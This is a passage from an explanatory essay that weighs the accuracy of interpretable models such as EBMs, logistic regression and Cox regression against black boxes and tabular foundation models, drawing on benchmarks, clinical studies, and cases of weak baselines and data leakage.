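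### Elo ratings and what they leave out

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Two models "play" on each dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. If their ratings are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their pairings, and one with a 400-point lead should win about 91%. The scale has no natural zero, so the organisers fixed the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1000.

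Like average ranks, Elo ignores the size of the gaps. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report how much lower the best model's error is on each dataset, as a percentage of the error of the model in question, averaged over all datasets. These are some of the figures from June 2025:

| Model | Elo | Average gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network), averaged | 1569 | 6.4% |
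| LightGBM (boosted trees), averaged | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), averaged | 1489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost, averaged | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM, averaged | 1292 | 14.4% |
| XGBoost, default | 1229 | 12.4% |
| EBM, default | 1202 | 16.0% |
| Random forest, averaged | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Random forest, default | 1000 | 21.0% |

LightGBM rates 240 points above the EBM, so it should beat it on about 80% of datasets. The EBM still rates above the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction.

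The EBM's disadvantage looks smaller when measured by error gaps. Suppose the best model on some dataset has an AUC of 0.900, which TabArena counts as an error of 0.100. The EBM's gap of 14.4% would mean an error of 0.117 and an AUC of 0.883, while LightGBM's gap of 8.3% would mean an AUC of 0.891. The EBM would then trail LightGBM by 0.8 AUC points, about the same as the difference between the EBM and XGBoost in Kentucky.

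In the table, the averaged EBM has a higher Elo than XGBoost with default settings, which implies that it should beat XGBoost on about 59% of datasets, but the EBM's average gap to the best model is larger. The most likely explanation is that the EBM wins somewhat more often but loses by more when it loses. That would fit the earlier results, where it matched boosting on income and house values but did much worse on bike rentals.

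### The standings in 2026

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a copy of the leaderboard from June 2026, lists XGBoost at 1375, the EBM at 1272 and linear models at 962. LightGBM is about 160 points above the EBM, which means it wins about 72% of their pairings. The ratings depend on which other models have entered, so the EBM's fall from 1292 doesn't mean it has got worse.

Linear models rate below even the default random forest, and XGBoost should beat them on more than 90% of datasets. This is strong evidence against using a plain linear model on raw columns, but it doesn't fully test Rudin's claim, which concerns data after preprocessing. Erickson and colleagues did no feature engineering and acknowledge that it could change the ranking. On the FICO data, thresholding the inputs was enough to make logistic regression perform as well as XGBoost.

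The larger change is at the top of the ranking, where four other methods rated above XGBoost in 2025 and twelve entries do in Codesota's copy. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables, now lead. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (mindfulmodeler, 2026) names RealTabPFN v2.5 as the best of them on TabArena. By May 2026, a newer version, TabPFN-3, was first on small tables, according to Wizwand, a site that compiles leaderboards.

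### The claim that 70% of datasets don't need a black box

A study of nearly 100 datasets, which François Candelon and colleagues publicised in *Harvard Business Review*, gives a much more favourable figure for transparent models. According to the summary of their article in INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), a more explainable model could be used "without sacrificing accuracy" 70% of the time. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* gives almost the same figure. Neither piece says how large a loss of accuracy would count as a sacrifice.

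The study's own results are hard to reconcile with this. It covered 90 datasets with yes/no outcomes and scored the models mainly by F1. The best black box beat the best transparent model on 62 datasets (68.89%), and the transparent model did at least as well on the other 28 (31%). The study counted any shortfall by the transparent model, however small, as a win for the black box. The magazine article may have treated small losses as ties and arrived at a similar percentage by coincidence, or someone may have reversed the figure.

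The transparent models were tiny decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions, limited to seven elements each. The researchers included no additive models. The black boxes were random forests, support vector machines, neural networks with one hidden layer, and versions of the three transparent methods with more than 50 elements. The researchers did not test gradient boosting. They also picked the best transparent model and the best black box by their scores on the test data, which tends to favour the group with more candidates, in this case the black boxes.

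I think the most useful result is how unevenly the losses fell. On most datasets the two kinds of model were close, and on a few the black box was far ahead. (On a few others, the transparent model was.)

The researchers also tried training the small models on the best black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. This raised the small models' F1 slightly on average, perhaps because the black box had smoothed out some of the noise. Some of the newer designs below use the same method.

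### How TabPFN predicts

An ordinary model learns from one table. TabPFN, the first well-known tabular foundation model, learns beforehand from a huge number of artificial ones. A program invents a random rule that links some columns to an outcome, generates rows from it and hides the outcome in some of the rows. The network reads the complete rows, $D$, and predicts the hidden outcome $y$ of a row with inputs $x$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the log loss

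$$-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$$

averaged over all these tables. Here $q_\theta$ is the probability the network gives to the true outcome. The network never learns what any particular column means. It learns how to get from a set of examples to a forecast.

A lender would give the network data on, say, 2,000 past borrowers with known outcomes, together with the new applicant's data. The network returns the applicant's probability of default without changing any of its weights. An operation called attention repeatedly updates the network's internal description of each row by mixing in information from the other rows, recalculating the mixing proportions each time.

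TabPFN is an even harder black box to follow than a boosted ensemble, which is a fixed function that a person with enough patience could trace tree by tree. In TabPFN, the effect of a missed payment depends on the applicant's other inputs and on every past borrower in the table, and the model has no curve or weight for missed payments.

### Has the gap grown since 2025?

TabPFNv2, released in early 2025, could handle only small tables, with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features. Erickson and colleagues found that it beat the other methods by a large margin on the 33 TabArena datasets within those limits. It ranked first on 11 of the full 51 datasets, more than any other entry, even though the organisers substituted the default random forest's results wherever it couldn't run.

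A direct comparison with the EBM comes from Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. They tested a newer foundation model, TabICLv2, on classification tasks from four benchmark collections and capped the training data at 1,600 rows. The figures are mean accuracies:

| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
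|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 0.872 | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.764 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 0.880 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.806 |
| TALENT | 181 | 0.830 | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 0.839 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.780 |

The EBM is within a point of CatBoost on three of the four collections and two points behind on the other. It is 1.4 to 5.1 points behind TabICLv2, a foundation model. Several of these results are therefore near-ties if boosted trees are taken as the best available black box, but the EBM looks clearly worse when compared with the foundation model. Eisenberg and colleagues were promoting their own model and ran the baselines at fixed settings, so tuning might recover some of the EBM's deficit, though I doubt it would recover five points.

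The gap was larger when the models predicted amounts. On 119 regression datasets, the average error relative to the spread of the outcomes was 0.479 for TabICLv2, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.601 for the EBM.

There is less evidence for larger tables. In 2025, foundation models mostly couldn't run on them, and the strongest black boxes there were ordinary neural networks and boosted trees. By May 2026, Wizwand ranked TabPFN-3-Thinking first on tables of 10,000 to 100,000 rows, with an Elo of 2,146. The runner-up had 1,907, so the leader should win about 80% of their pairings. On small tables, the leader was 82 points ahead of the runner-up. These figures suggest that foundation models are no longer just a small-data method, but they don't show how the EBM ranks on tables of 10,000 to 100,000 rows or how large the differences in error are.

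A commercial test gave similar results but deserves less weight. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, updated October 2026) compared 13 models on 19 datasets. Foundation models took the top places, with LimiX-2 first at 1503 on the test's own Elo scale and LightGBM far behind at 673. But logistic regression (554) rated above XGBoost (527), whereas TabArena rated XGBoost far above logistic regression, so I suspect that XGBoost's settings were poor. The test didn't include an EBM.

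### A linear formula for each case

Some researchers have tried to make the foundation models' accuracy available in a readable form. Eisenberg and colleagues' design, TICL³, gives every case its own linear formula:

- TabICLv2 predicts probabilities for each training row without seeing that row's outcome.
- A single linear model, shared by all cases, learns to reproduce those probabilities from the named columns.
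- For a new case, TabICLv2 picks out the 400 training rows that it represents as most similar, and a second linear model learns to correct the first one's errors on those rows.
- The program adds the two sets of weights together and uses the resulting formula for the prediction.

Suppose the shared model adds 0.003 to an applicant's default score for each percentage point of her credit limit that she uses, and the local correction adds another 0.001. If she uses 80% and the average borrower uses 50%, her credit use adds 30 × 0.004, or 0.12, to her score.

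TICL³ was 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2 across the four collections. It beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons, and its mean accuracy was higher than the EBM's on every collection. Training sets were capped at 1,600 rows, so these results apply only to small tables.

TICL³ isn't a transparent model in the sense used here. A reader can follow the final sum, but can't see how the program chose the 400 rows or where the probabilities that both linear models learned to copy came from. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a column with a weight of zero may still have influenced which rows the program retrieved, and that a small change in the inputs can shift the explanation substantially.

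In one of their experiments, on ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was right 76.1% of the time, and adding the opaque local corrections raised this to 89.9%. The shared model is the only part that an auditor could read once and then apply to everybody.

TICL³'s weights are also an imperfect guide to which columns determine an outcome. The researchers tested them on four artificial tasks where these columns were known for each outcome. LIME, a standard method for explaining a black box after the fact, identified the columns more accurately when applied to TabICLv2 than TICL³'s weights did.

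### A weighted vote of similar cases

KernelICL uses in-context kernel regression, which averages the known outcomes of training rows and gives more weight to those similar to the new case:

$$\hat p=\sum_i w_i\,y_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if past borrower $i$ defaulted and 0 otherwise. If a version of the model weighted 20 neighbours equally and 13 of them had defaulted, it would forecast a 65% chance of default. A loan officer could look up the files of all 20 borrowers.

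The officer still cannot see why the model picked those 20 neighbours. The weights $w_i$ come from the foundation model's internal representation of the rows, and no formula in terms of debts or missed payments explains why it treats two borrowers as similar. The officer might see that the neighbours resemble the applicant in age and income without knowing whether either affected the choice.

In Eisenberg and colleagues' tests, a version of KernelICL that weights rows smoothly by similarity was 0.5 to 4.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2. It beat the EBM on two collections, tied on BeyondArena and lost on CC-18. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, so KernelICL's own developers might get better results with it.

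### Networks with named features

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) adds a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary neural network trained on a single table. The autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal activity as a longer list of features, only some of which are active for any given case. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. To interpret each feature, a separate program looks for a short rule describing the training cases that strongly activate it.

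The autoencoder barely reduced accuracy compared with the original network. XGBoost still had a higher F1 than XNNTab on six of the seven datasets, by 0.004 to 0.064, while XNNTab was 0.002 higher on the seventh.

Elhadri and colleagues' model predicts from feature activations that a black-box network computes. The rules only label the features and aren't used to predict, although Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable. In the income data, one feature is labeled "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week", but 978 people strongly activate it and the label is false for 742 of them. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that they derive the rules after the fact and can't always find one.

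The number of features is another obstacle. A typical prediction involves about 29 active features for income and about 115 for a forest-cover dataset. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), an earlier paper on the same model, noted that several of the rules were redundant and that pruning might help. The only transparent models in either paper's main comparison were logistic regression and decision trees, so it's unclear whether XNNTab predicts any better than an EBM, whose curves a person can follow.

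## Does machine learning beat logistic regression in clinical prediction?

Logistic regression has long been the standard way to predict illness and death, so medical researchers usually test newer methods against it. In the large tabular benchmarks it ranked far below boosted trees. On patient records the gap is often much smaller, and in some studies there is none.

### A review of 282 comparisons

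Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) pooled the results of such tests in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. They searched the medical database Medline for articles published between January 2016 and August 2017, and kept 71 of the 927 they found. They excluded papers that introduced a new method, which removed many papers by researchers with a model to promote. They also excluded models that made predictions for single images or signals.

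Most of the studies were small. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and eight events per predictor, where an event is a case of the less common outcome, such as a death.

The team found 282 usable comparisons in 58 of the papers. They rated a comparison as low risk only if the validation was clearly sound and both models had clearly had the same treatment in four respects:

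- the predictors on offer;
- any selection among those predictors before fitting;
- the handling of continuous measurements, such as age;
- any correction for a rare outcome.

If a paper was unclear on even one of these points, the comparison counted as high risk.

They measured the gap between two models as a difference in logit AUC:

$$\text{logit(AUC)}=\ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}$$

This scale stretches the top of the range, where gains are harder to make. Going from 0.75 to 0.77 adds 0.11, and going from 0.95 to 0.97 adds 0.53.

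To turn a difference in logits back into ordinary AUC, we need a starting point. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, its logit is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. A machine learning model with a lead of 0.34 in logits has a logit of 1.44, and $1/(1+e^{-1.44})$ gives an AUC of 0.81. Starting from 0.90, the same lead would raise the AUC only to 0.93.

| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning's lead in logit AUC (95% interval) | Its AUC if logistic regression scores 0.750 |
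|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.750 (0.715 to 0.782) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.808 (0.786 to 0.828) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.794 (0.772 to 0.814) |

Machine learning clearly outperformed logistic regression only in comparisons with possible flaws in their methods. A common flaw was using all the data, including the test patients, to choose settings or predictors. This pattern suggests that poor methods exaggerated the benefits of machine learning, although these studies may also have differed in other ways, such as the kind of data they used.

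The low-risk result is less precise than the review's title suggests. Its interval is compatible with machine learning leading by about three AUC points on average, or trailing by about as much. The review is good evidence against a large average advantage, but it can't rule out one as small as XGBoost's 0.8-point lead over the explainable boosting machine in Kentucky.

### What the average combines

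The "machine learning" category in this review includes models that aren't black boxes. The most common method, used in 30 of the 71 studies, was the single classification tree, which a person can often read. Trees did worse than the other machine learning methods, so leaving them out would move the average in favour of machine learning. Most of the neural networks were also simple, with a single hidden layer in 22 of the 26 studies that used them.

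There is little sign that logistic regression kept up because experts had built curves and combinations of inputs into it by hand. Only seven studies examined whether a predictor's effect was nonlinear, and 63 didn't mention interactions. Most of the regressions were probably plain, and better preparation might have improved them, as it did on the FICO data. The machine learning models may also have had room to improve, because for the most common methods at least half of the studies were unclear about how they chose the settings.

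Small samples are a stronger objection. Flexible models need more data because they have more to learn from it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, cite a study in which a random forest needed more than 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression to perform stably. The median in the review was eight events per predictor, so many of its random forests were unlikely to reach their best performance. Logistic regression models often lack data too. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which 73% of them had samples below the recommended minimum.

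Christodoulou and colleagues also found no lead for machine learning in the 23 comparisons with more than 100 predictors, where critics might expect it to be most useful. The median difference in AUC was −0.005. All 23 comparisons were at high risk of bias.

Narrower reviews have mostly found the same thing. *Predicting Outcome in Patients with Brain Injury* concludes that machine learning predicts recovery from traumatic brain injury or stroke no better than regression does. *Predicting Outcome of Traumatic Brain Injury* compared linear regression with several machine learning methods on one group of patients and found similar accuracy when outcomes were classified only as good or bad. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* cites a review that found negligible gains from machine learning in predicting five-year breast cancer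 survival.

Some stroke patients don't recover even after surgeons reopen the blocked artery. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models for predicting this. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The models came from different studies with different patients, so the means are a poor way to compare the methods. Overfitting to small samples in some of the machine learning models could explain their wide range.

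### Registries with hundreds of thousands of patients

If small samples were the main reason machine learning and logistic regression tied, machine learning should do better on national registries. Three studies from 2026 used very large registries and found mixed results.

In *Practical Limits of Preoperative Registry-based Risk Prediction After Bariatric Surgery*, Monshizadeh, Rezvani and colleagues (2026) used the records of 702,614 people who had weight-loss surgery in the United States. They trained logistic regression and XGBoost on operations from 2020 to 2022 and tested both on operations from 2023. This is more realistic than a random split, because hospitals use a model on patients who come after those it was trained on.

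XGBoost and logistic regression both did poorly at predicting complications within 30 days of surgery from 30 facts known beforehand. XGBoost's AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the operation and the outcome. Logistic regression averaged about 0.60, and neither model had a consistent advantage. These similar, low scores suggest that the 30 facts contain little information about who will have complications. They don't show that logistic regression would match XGBoost on an outcome that is easier to predict.

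Apanisile, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Immunosuppressive regimens and long-term kidney transplant outcomes*, studied 228,855 recipients of kidneys from deceased donors to predict how long the kidney and the patient would survive. Many patients were still alive when the records ended. The usual transparent model for such data is Cox regression, which gives each factor a hazard ratio, the number by which it multiplies the risk at any given time. Here, diabetes multiplied the risk of losing the kidney by 1.63, and being on dialysis at transplant multiplied it by 1.57. A patient with both had about 2.6 times the risk of an otherwise identical patient with neither.

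The team held out a quarter of the patients and scored the models by the C-index, which extends AUC to survival times. The C-index is the chance that, of two comparable patients, the model predicts a higher risk for the one whose kidney fails (or who dies) first.

| Model | Kidney failure | Death |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, adapted for survival | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Cox regression | 0.687 | 0.703 |
| Support vector machine | 0.687 | 0.703 |
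| Cox regression with a penalty on its weights | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Random survival forest | 0.680 | 0.700 |

XGBoost leads Cox regression by 0.2 points on both outcomes, which would matter very little to a patient. Apanisile and colleagues chose the settings from defaults and earlier literature, so tuning might have widened the lead. The inputs may also have helped Cox regression. One of the strongest predictors, the Kidney Donor Profile Index, already summarises several facts about the donor, much as the external risk estimate in the FICO data summarises other risk markers.

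Black boxes have a clearer lead in the largest of the three studies. *Simple models match complex AI in surgery risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a preprint that used 69 facts known before surgery to predict four outcomes within 30 days. The researchers trained their models on almost five million operations from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on 963,565 from 2024. The best model by AUC was an FT-Transformer, an attention-based neural network for tabular data. Its AUC ranged from 0.755 to 0.955, and logistic regression's was 0.010 to 0.030 lower.

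Yesil goes too far in calling these margins "razor-thin" and concluding that the "math is already good enough". With a test set this large, a gap of one to three points is unlikely to be due to chance unless the outcome is extremely rare, and it can matter more than it seems when scores are already high. If logistic regression scored 0.945 and the transformer 0.955, the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order would fall from 5.5% to 4.5%, a drop of nearly a fifth. Hospitals may still prefer the simpler model, but they would give up some accuracy.

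### Calibration

The 2019 review's finding of "no performance benefit" is about AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. But doctors and patients often act on the predicted risk itself, for example when they weigh an operation against its dangers. AUC doesn't test whether those risks are accurate, and 56 of the 71 studies didn't address calibration. Only one measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model would do more good than harm.

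Rebalancing the training data, a common way of dealing with rare outcomes, makes calibration worse. Suppose 2% of patients die, and a researcher rebalances the data so that half of the cases are deaths. This multiplies the odds of death by 49. A patient whose true risk is 5% has odds of 0.053, which become 2.58, so the model gives her a 72% risk of dying. The error doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Christodoulou and colleagues call these forecasts unacceptable for clinical use unless someone corrects them.

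In the weight-loss study, Monshizadeh and colleagues rebalanced the rare outcomes for XGBoost but not for logistic regression, which would count as a risk of bias under the 2019 review's criteria. Readmission after sleeve gastrectomy, the most common operation, allows a more useful comparison of the two models. The calibration slope is 1 for ideal forecasts and below 1 when a model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low. For readmission, it was 0.976 for XGBoost and 1.021 for logistic regression, so both were close to ideal. Both models were badly calibrated for leaks from the surgical join, which affected 0.2% of patients.

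Hu and colleagues raise a related problem, which they call stability. If researchers repeated the whole process with a new sample of the same size, the new model might have a similar AUC but give a particular patient a very different risk estimate. This can happen with any method when the sample is small, but methods that need more data are more prone to it. They conclude that better data would improve clinical predictions more than complex models would.

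### Reading the whole hospital record

Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), a team from Google and three universities, reported a much larger advantage for a black box in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*. They used the records of 216,221 hospital stays at two US hospitals, training neural networks on 194,470 and keeping the rest for testing. They gave the networks everything in the record, including doctors' and nurses' free-text notes, instead of choosing a few dozen variables. By discharge, the average stay had 216,744 separate pieces of data.

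They compared the networks with three traditional scores on the held-out stays:

| Outcome | Time of prediction | Neural networks, hospitals A and B | Traditional score, hospitals A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 24 hours after admission | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days | Discharge | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 24 hours after admission | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.76, 0.74 |

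Gaps of seven to eleven AUC points are far larger than those in the registry studies, and they would affect work on the wards. Staff at hospital A would have to check, on average, 7.4 patients flagged by the network to find one who would die, compared with 14.3 flagged by the traditional score.

But the neural networks had more information than the traditional models. The traditional score for deaths was a logistic regression with 28 factors, while the networks could use tens of thousands. The comparison shows that the new system beat the old one, which is what a hospital would want to know, but not how much of the gain came from the neural networks and how much from the extra data.

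The paper's supplement makes a fairer comparison by letting logistic regression also use the full record. In predicting deaths, the regression scored 0.93 at hospital A and 0.91 at hospital B. This reduces the networks' lead from ten points at hospital A and seven at hospital B to two at each, so most of the original gap seems to have come from the extra data. Even this result doesn't clearly favor transparent models, though, because a clinician can't take in the regression's thousands of weights as she can a 28-factor score.

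Rajkomar and colleagues also tried to show what information the networks had used. For one woman with advanced breast cancer, who died ten days after admission, the network estimated a 19.9% risk of death and the traditional score estimated 9.3%. A display highlighted the relevant parts of her record, including notes about fluid and infection around her lungs. But the researchers made this display using separate networks, each trained on one type of data, so it doesn't directly show how the main system reached its forecast.

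### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But one of the readable rules that another program learned from the same data was that asthma *lowered* the risk of death.

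The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the rule and sent these patients home would have put them in danger. The researchers decided against using the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

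Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia problem in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Their additive model with pairwise interaction terms, a forerunner of the explainable boosting machine, had an AUC of 0.858. A boosted black box scored 0.849, a random forest 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. Gaps of about 0.01 could easily be noise in a test set of a few thousand patients, so the safest conclusion is that the additive model was not measurably less accurate than the others.

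They also predicted readmission within 30 days, using almost 4,000 inputs and far more patients. The additive model scored 0.783, boosting 0.784 and logistic regression 0.752. If they had compared boosting only with logistic regression, transparent models would have appeared to score about 0.03 lower.

The asthma effect was easy to see in the additive model because asthma had its own negative term. Doctors could question that term, and the researchers could remove it or change its sign without retraining the rest of the model. Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same extra care. Correcting the term might slightly lower the measured AUC while making the model safer.

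### Notes, images and waveforms

Nearly all of these ties involve tables of named measurements. Hu and colleagues doubt that machine learning adds much on such tables, but they accept that it is clearly better with medical images and text, and they list signals among its strengths. *Predicting Outcome in Patients with Brain Injury* makes a similar exception for brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and genetic data.

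Logistic regression struggles with raw signals such as electrocardiograms, which record the heart's voltage hundreds of times a second. A regression on the raw recording would need a fixed weight for, say, the voltage at 2.4 seconds, but at that moment one patient's heart may be in mid-beat and another's between beats. The useful information is in the shape and timing of the beats, which a neural network can learn to recognise wherever they occur.

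With free text, much of the gain can come simply from including the notes. *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (2026) first used conventional models and basic patient information to predict deaths after discharge. Adding the notes improved those models' predictions. The paper's own method then beat the conventional models by a further 2% to 14% in AUC.

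*The foundational capabilities of large language models in predicting postoperative risks* reports that pretrained language models beat older word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, by 38.3 AUC points on 84,875 notes written before surgery. Since no AUC can exceed 100%, the embeddings must have scored below 62%, not far above guessing. The language models' lead would be smaller against a good conventional text model. Word embeddings aren't transparent either, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model.

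A specialist can sometimes turn an image into a table that a transparent model can use. The five-line score for breast lesions uses entries such as "irregular shape" and "spiculated margin". Anyone can follow the addition, but the score's accuracy depends on a radiologist's reading of the scan.

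## Which errors of method distort these comparisons?

Several of the comparisons described so far had faults that could have changed the result, such as a random forest left at default settings or a test set too small to detect a gap. Some of these faults favour black boxes and others favour transparent models, and knowing which helps a reader judge whether a reported tie or gap would remain in a better test.

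### A deep network with a weak rival

Comparisons can mislead when researchers put more work into one model than the other. If they tune a black box but use a plain regression, the black box may have an unfair advantage. Leaving the black box untuned can likewise favor the transparent model. A well-known example of a weak transparent model used for comparison comes from earthquake research.

In 2018 DeVries and colleagues, a team from Harvard and Google, published in *Nature* a neural network that forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. According to Scientific American, they used data on more than 131,000 earthquakes and divided the area around each main shock into cells 5 kilometres across. The network estimated the chance of at least one aftershock in each cell from the change in stress there. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the classical measure, Coulomb stress.

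Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reran the network and got the same AUC. It had six layers of 50 nodes and 12 stress inputs, which makes 13,451 adjustable parameters. They then fitted a logistic regression with two:

$$P(\text{aftershock})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1\log_{10}x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the sum of the absolute stress changes in the cell. This model's AUC was also 0.85. A second regression replaced stress with two measured quantities, the distance $r$ from the rupture and the average slip $d$ of the fault, both in metres:

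$$\text{log-odds}=10.18-2.32\log_{10}r+1.16\log_{10}d$$

For a cell 10 kilometres from a fault that slipped by one metre, the log-odds of an aftershock are 10.18 − 2.32 × 4, or 0.90, which is a 71% chance. At 100 kilometres, the chance is 19%. This three-parameter model had an AUC of 0.86.

Much the same team had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 in 2017 using single stress measures. The 2018 paper's abstract, which appears in Harvard FAS Research Computing's *deep learning of aftershock patterns*, reports that each of three such measures explained more than 98% of the variance in the network's predictions. So the jump from 0.58 to 0.85 showed the value of a better stress measure, and the deep network added no visible improvement.

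Uneven tuning is a hazard whenever researchers test their own method. According to *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), they tune their own model heavily and have little reason to improve the baselines, which they want to look bad. Supporters of transparent models have the same incentive.

Synced (2019) reports that when Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at DataRobot, criticised the network's evaluation, the Harvard and Google team questioned his knowledge of earthquakes. *Nature* published Mignan and Broccardo's comment, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, in October 2019. Another network might still do better. Mignan and Broccardo didn't report giving a network the distance and slip, for instance.

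Weak comparison models are still a problem in this field. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a neural network predicted weekly earthquake counts in map cells better than a linear model did, but the lead disappeared once the linear model had a separate baseline for each cell.

Preprocessing can also determine the result. Mignan and Broccardo's two-parameter regression worked because someone had already reduced the stress components to one sum and taken its logarithm. In the credit data, thresholding the features similarly made logistic regression as accurate as XGBoost. But coarse yes/no features, like those in the CORELS comparison, can reduce a black box's accuracy, bringing it closer to the transparent model's.

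### Leaked outcomes in civil war prediction

Preprocessing can also leak the outcome. Data leakage gives a model information in training or testing that it would not have in use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) divides it into three broad types: the training and test data are not properly separated, a feature is a stand-in for the outcome, or the test cases differ from the cases the claim is about.

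*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list from Princeton University, began with reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. It includes 48 of the 71 papers in Christodoulou's clinical review.

Kapoor and Narayanan then examined civil war prediction, where several researchers had reported that complex models were far better than logistic regression. They found 12 studies that used a separate test set and shared complete code and data. Four claimed that complex models were superior, and those four were the only ones with errors.

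The first, by Muchlinski and colleagues, used a random forest. More than 95% of the values in its test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. The team filled the gaps with a program that processed the training and test data together, including the data on whether a war had broken out.

Suppose the test data lack a country's agricultural exports for a peaceful year. The program fills in a figure typical of peaceful years in the training data. The forest then predicts peace from a figure that already depends on the correct answer.

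This kind of leakage helps a forest more than a regression. The filled-in values for peaceful years fell in a narrow range, which a tree can isolate with two splits. Logistic regression can't do this because it has a single weight for each variable.

Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Yu Wang, reused the filled-in training data. Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake by including columns that recorded the outcome under another name, such as other researchers' codings of whether a civil war was in progress.

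Kapoor and Narayanan reran all four studies with the errors and then without them. The table gives the best complex model and the best ordinary logistic regression in each.

| Study | Complex model, with leakage | Logistic regression, with leakage | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (AUC) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
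| Wang (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy) | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

The complex models' leads of 12 to 14 AUC points disappeared or shrank to one point. The regressions predicted about as accurately, even though political scientists had designed them to explain past wars and hadn't tuned them for prediction.

The Muchlinski result is the weakest evidence of a tie, because good models are hard to tell from bad ones on a test set with so little real data. Kaufman and colleagues also used a weak baseline, always predicting peace, which was right 86.1% of the time. Predicting that each country would stay as it was the year before was right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models did better.

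Leakage doesn't always favour the black box. In the Kaufman study, the leaked columns revealed so much about the outcome that logistic regression scored almost as well as the complex models, which made the two kinds of model look equally accurate.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year. Two of their columns, absences and past failures, included data from the year they were predicting. They kept the columns because the leak helped both kinds of model. But the civil war studies show that a leak can help one model more than another. XGBoost classified 89% of the students correctly and logistic regression 88%, and we can't tell how close they would have been without the leak.

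### Measures that hide a gap

Bell and colleagues also predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. XGBoost was only one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression (0.89 versus 0.88). But assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses, so the ranking at the top of the list mattered most. In the top quarter of each model's ranking, 85% of XGBoost's picks were correct, compared with 78% for the best transparent model, a decision tree.

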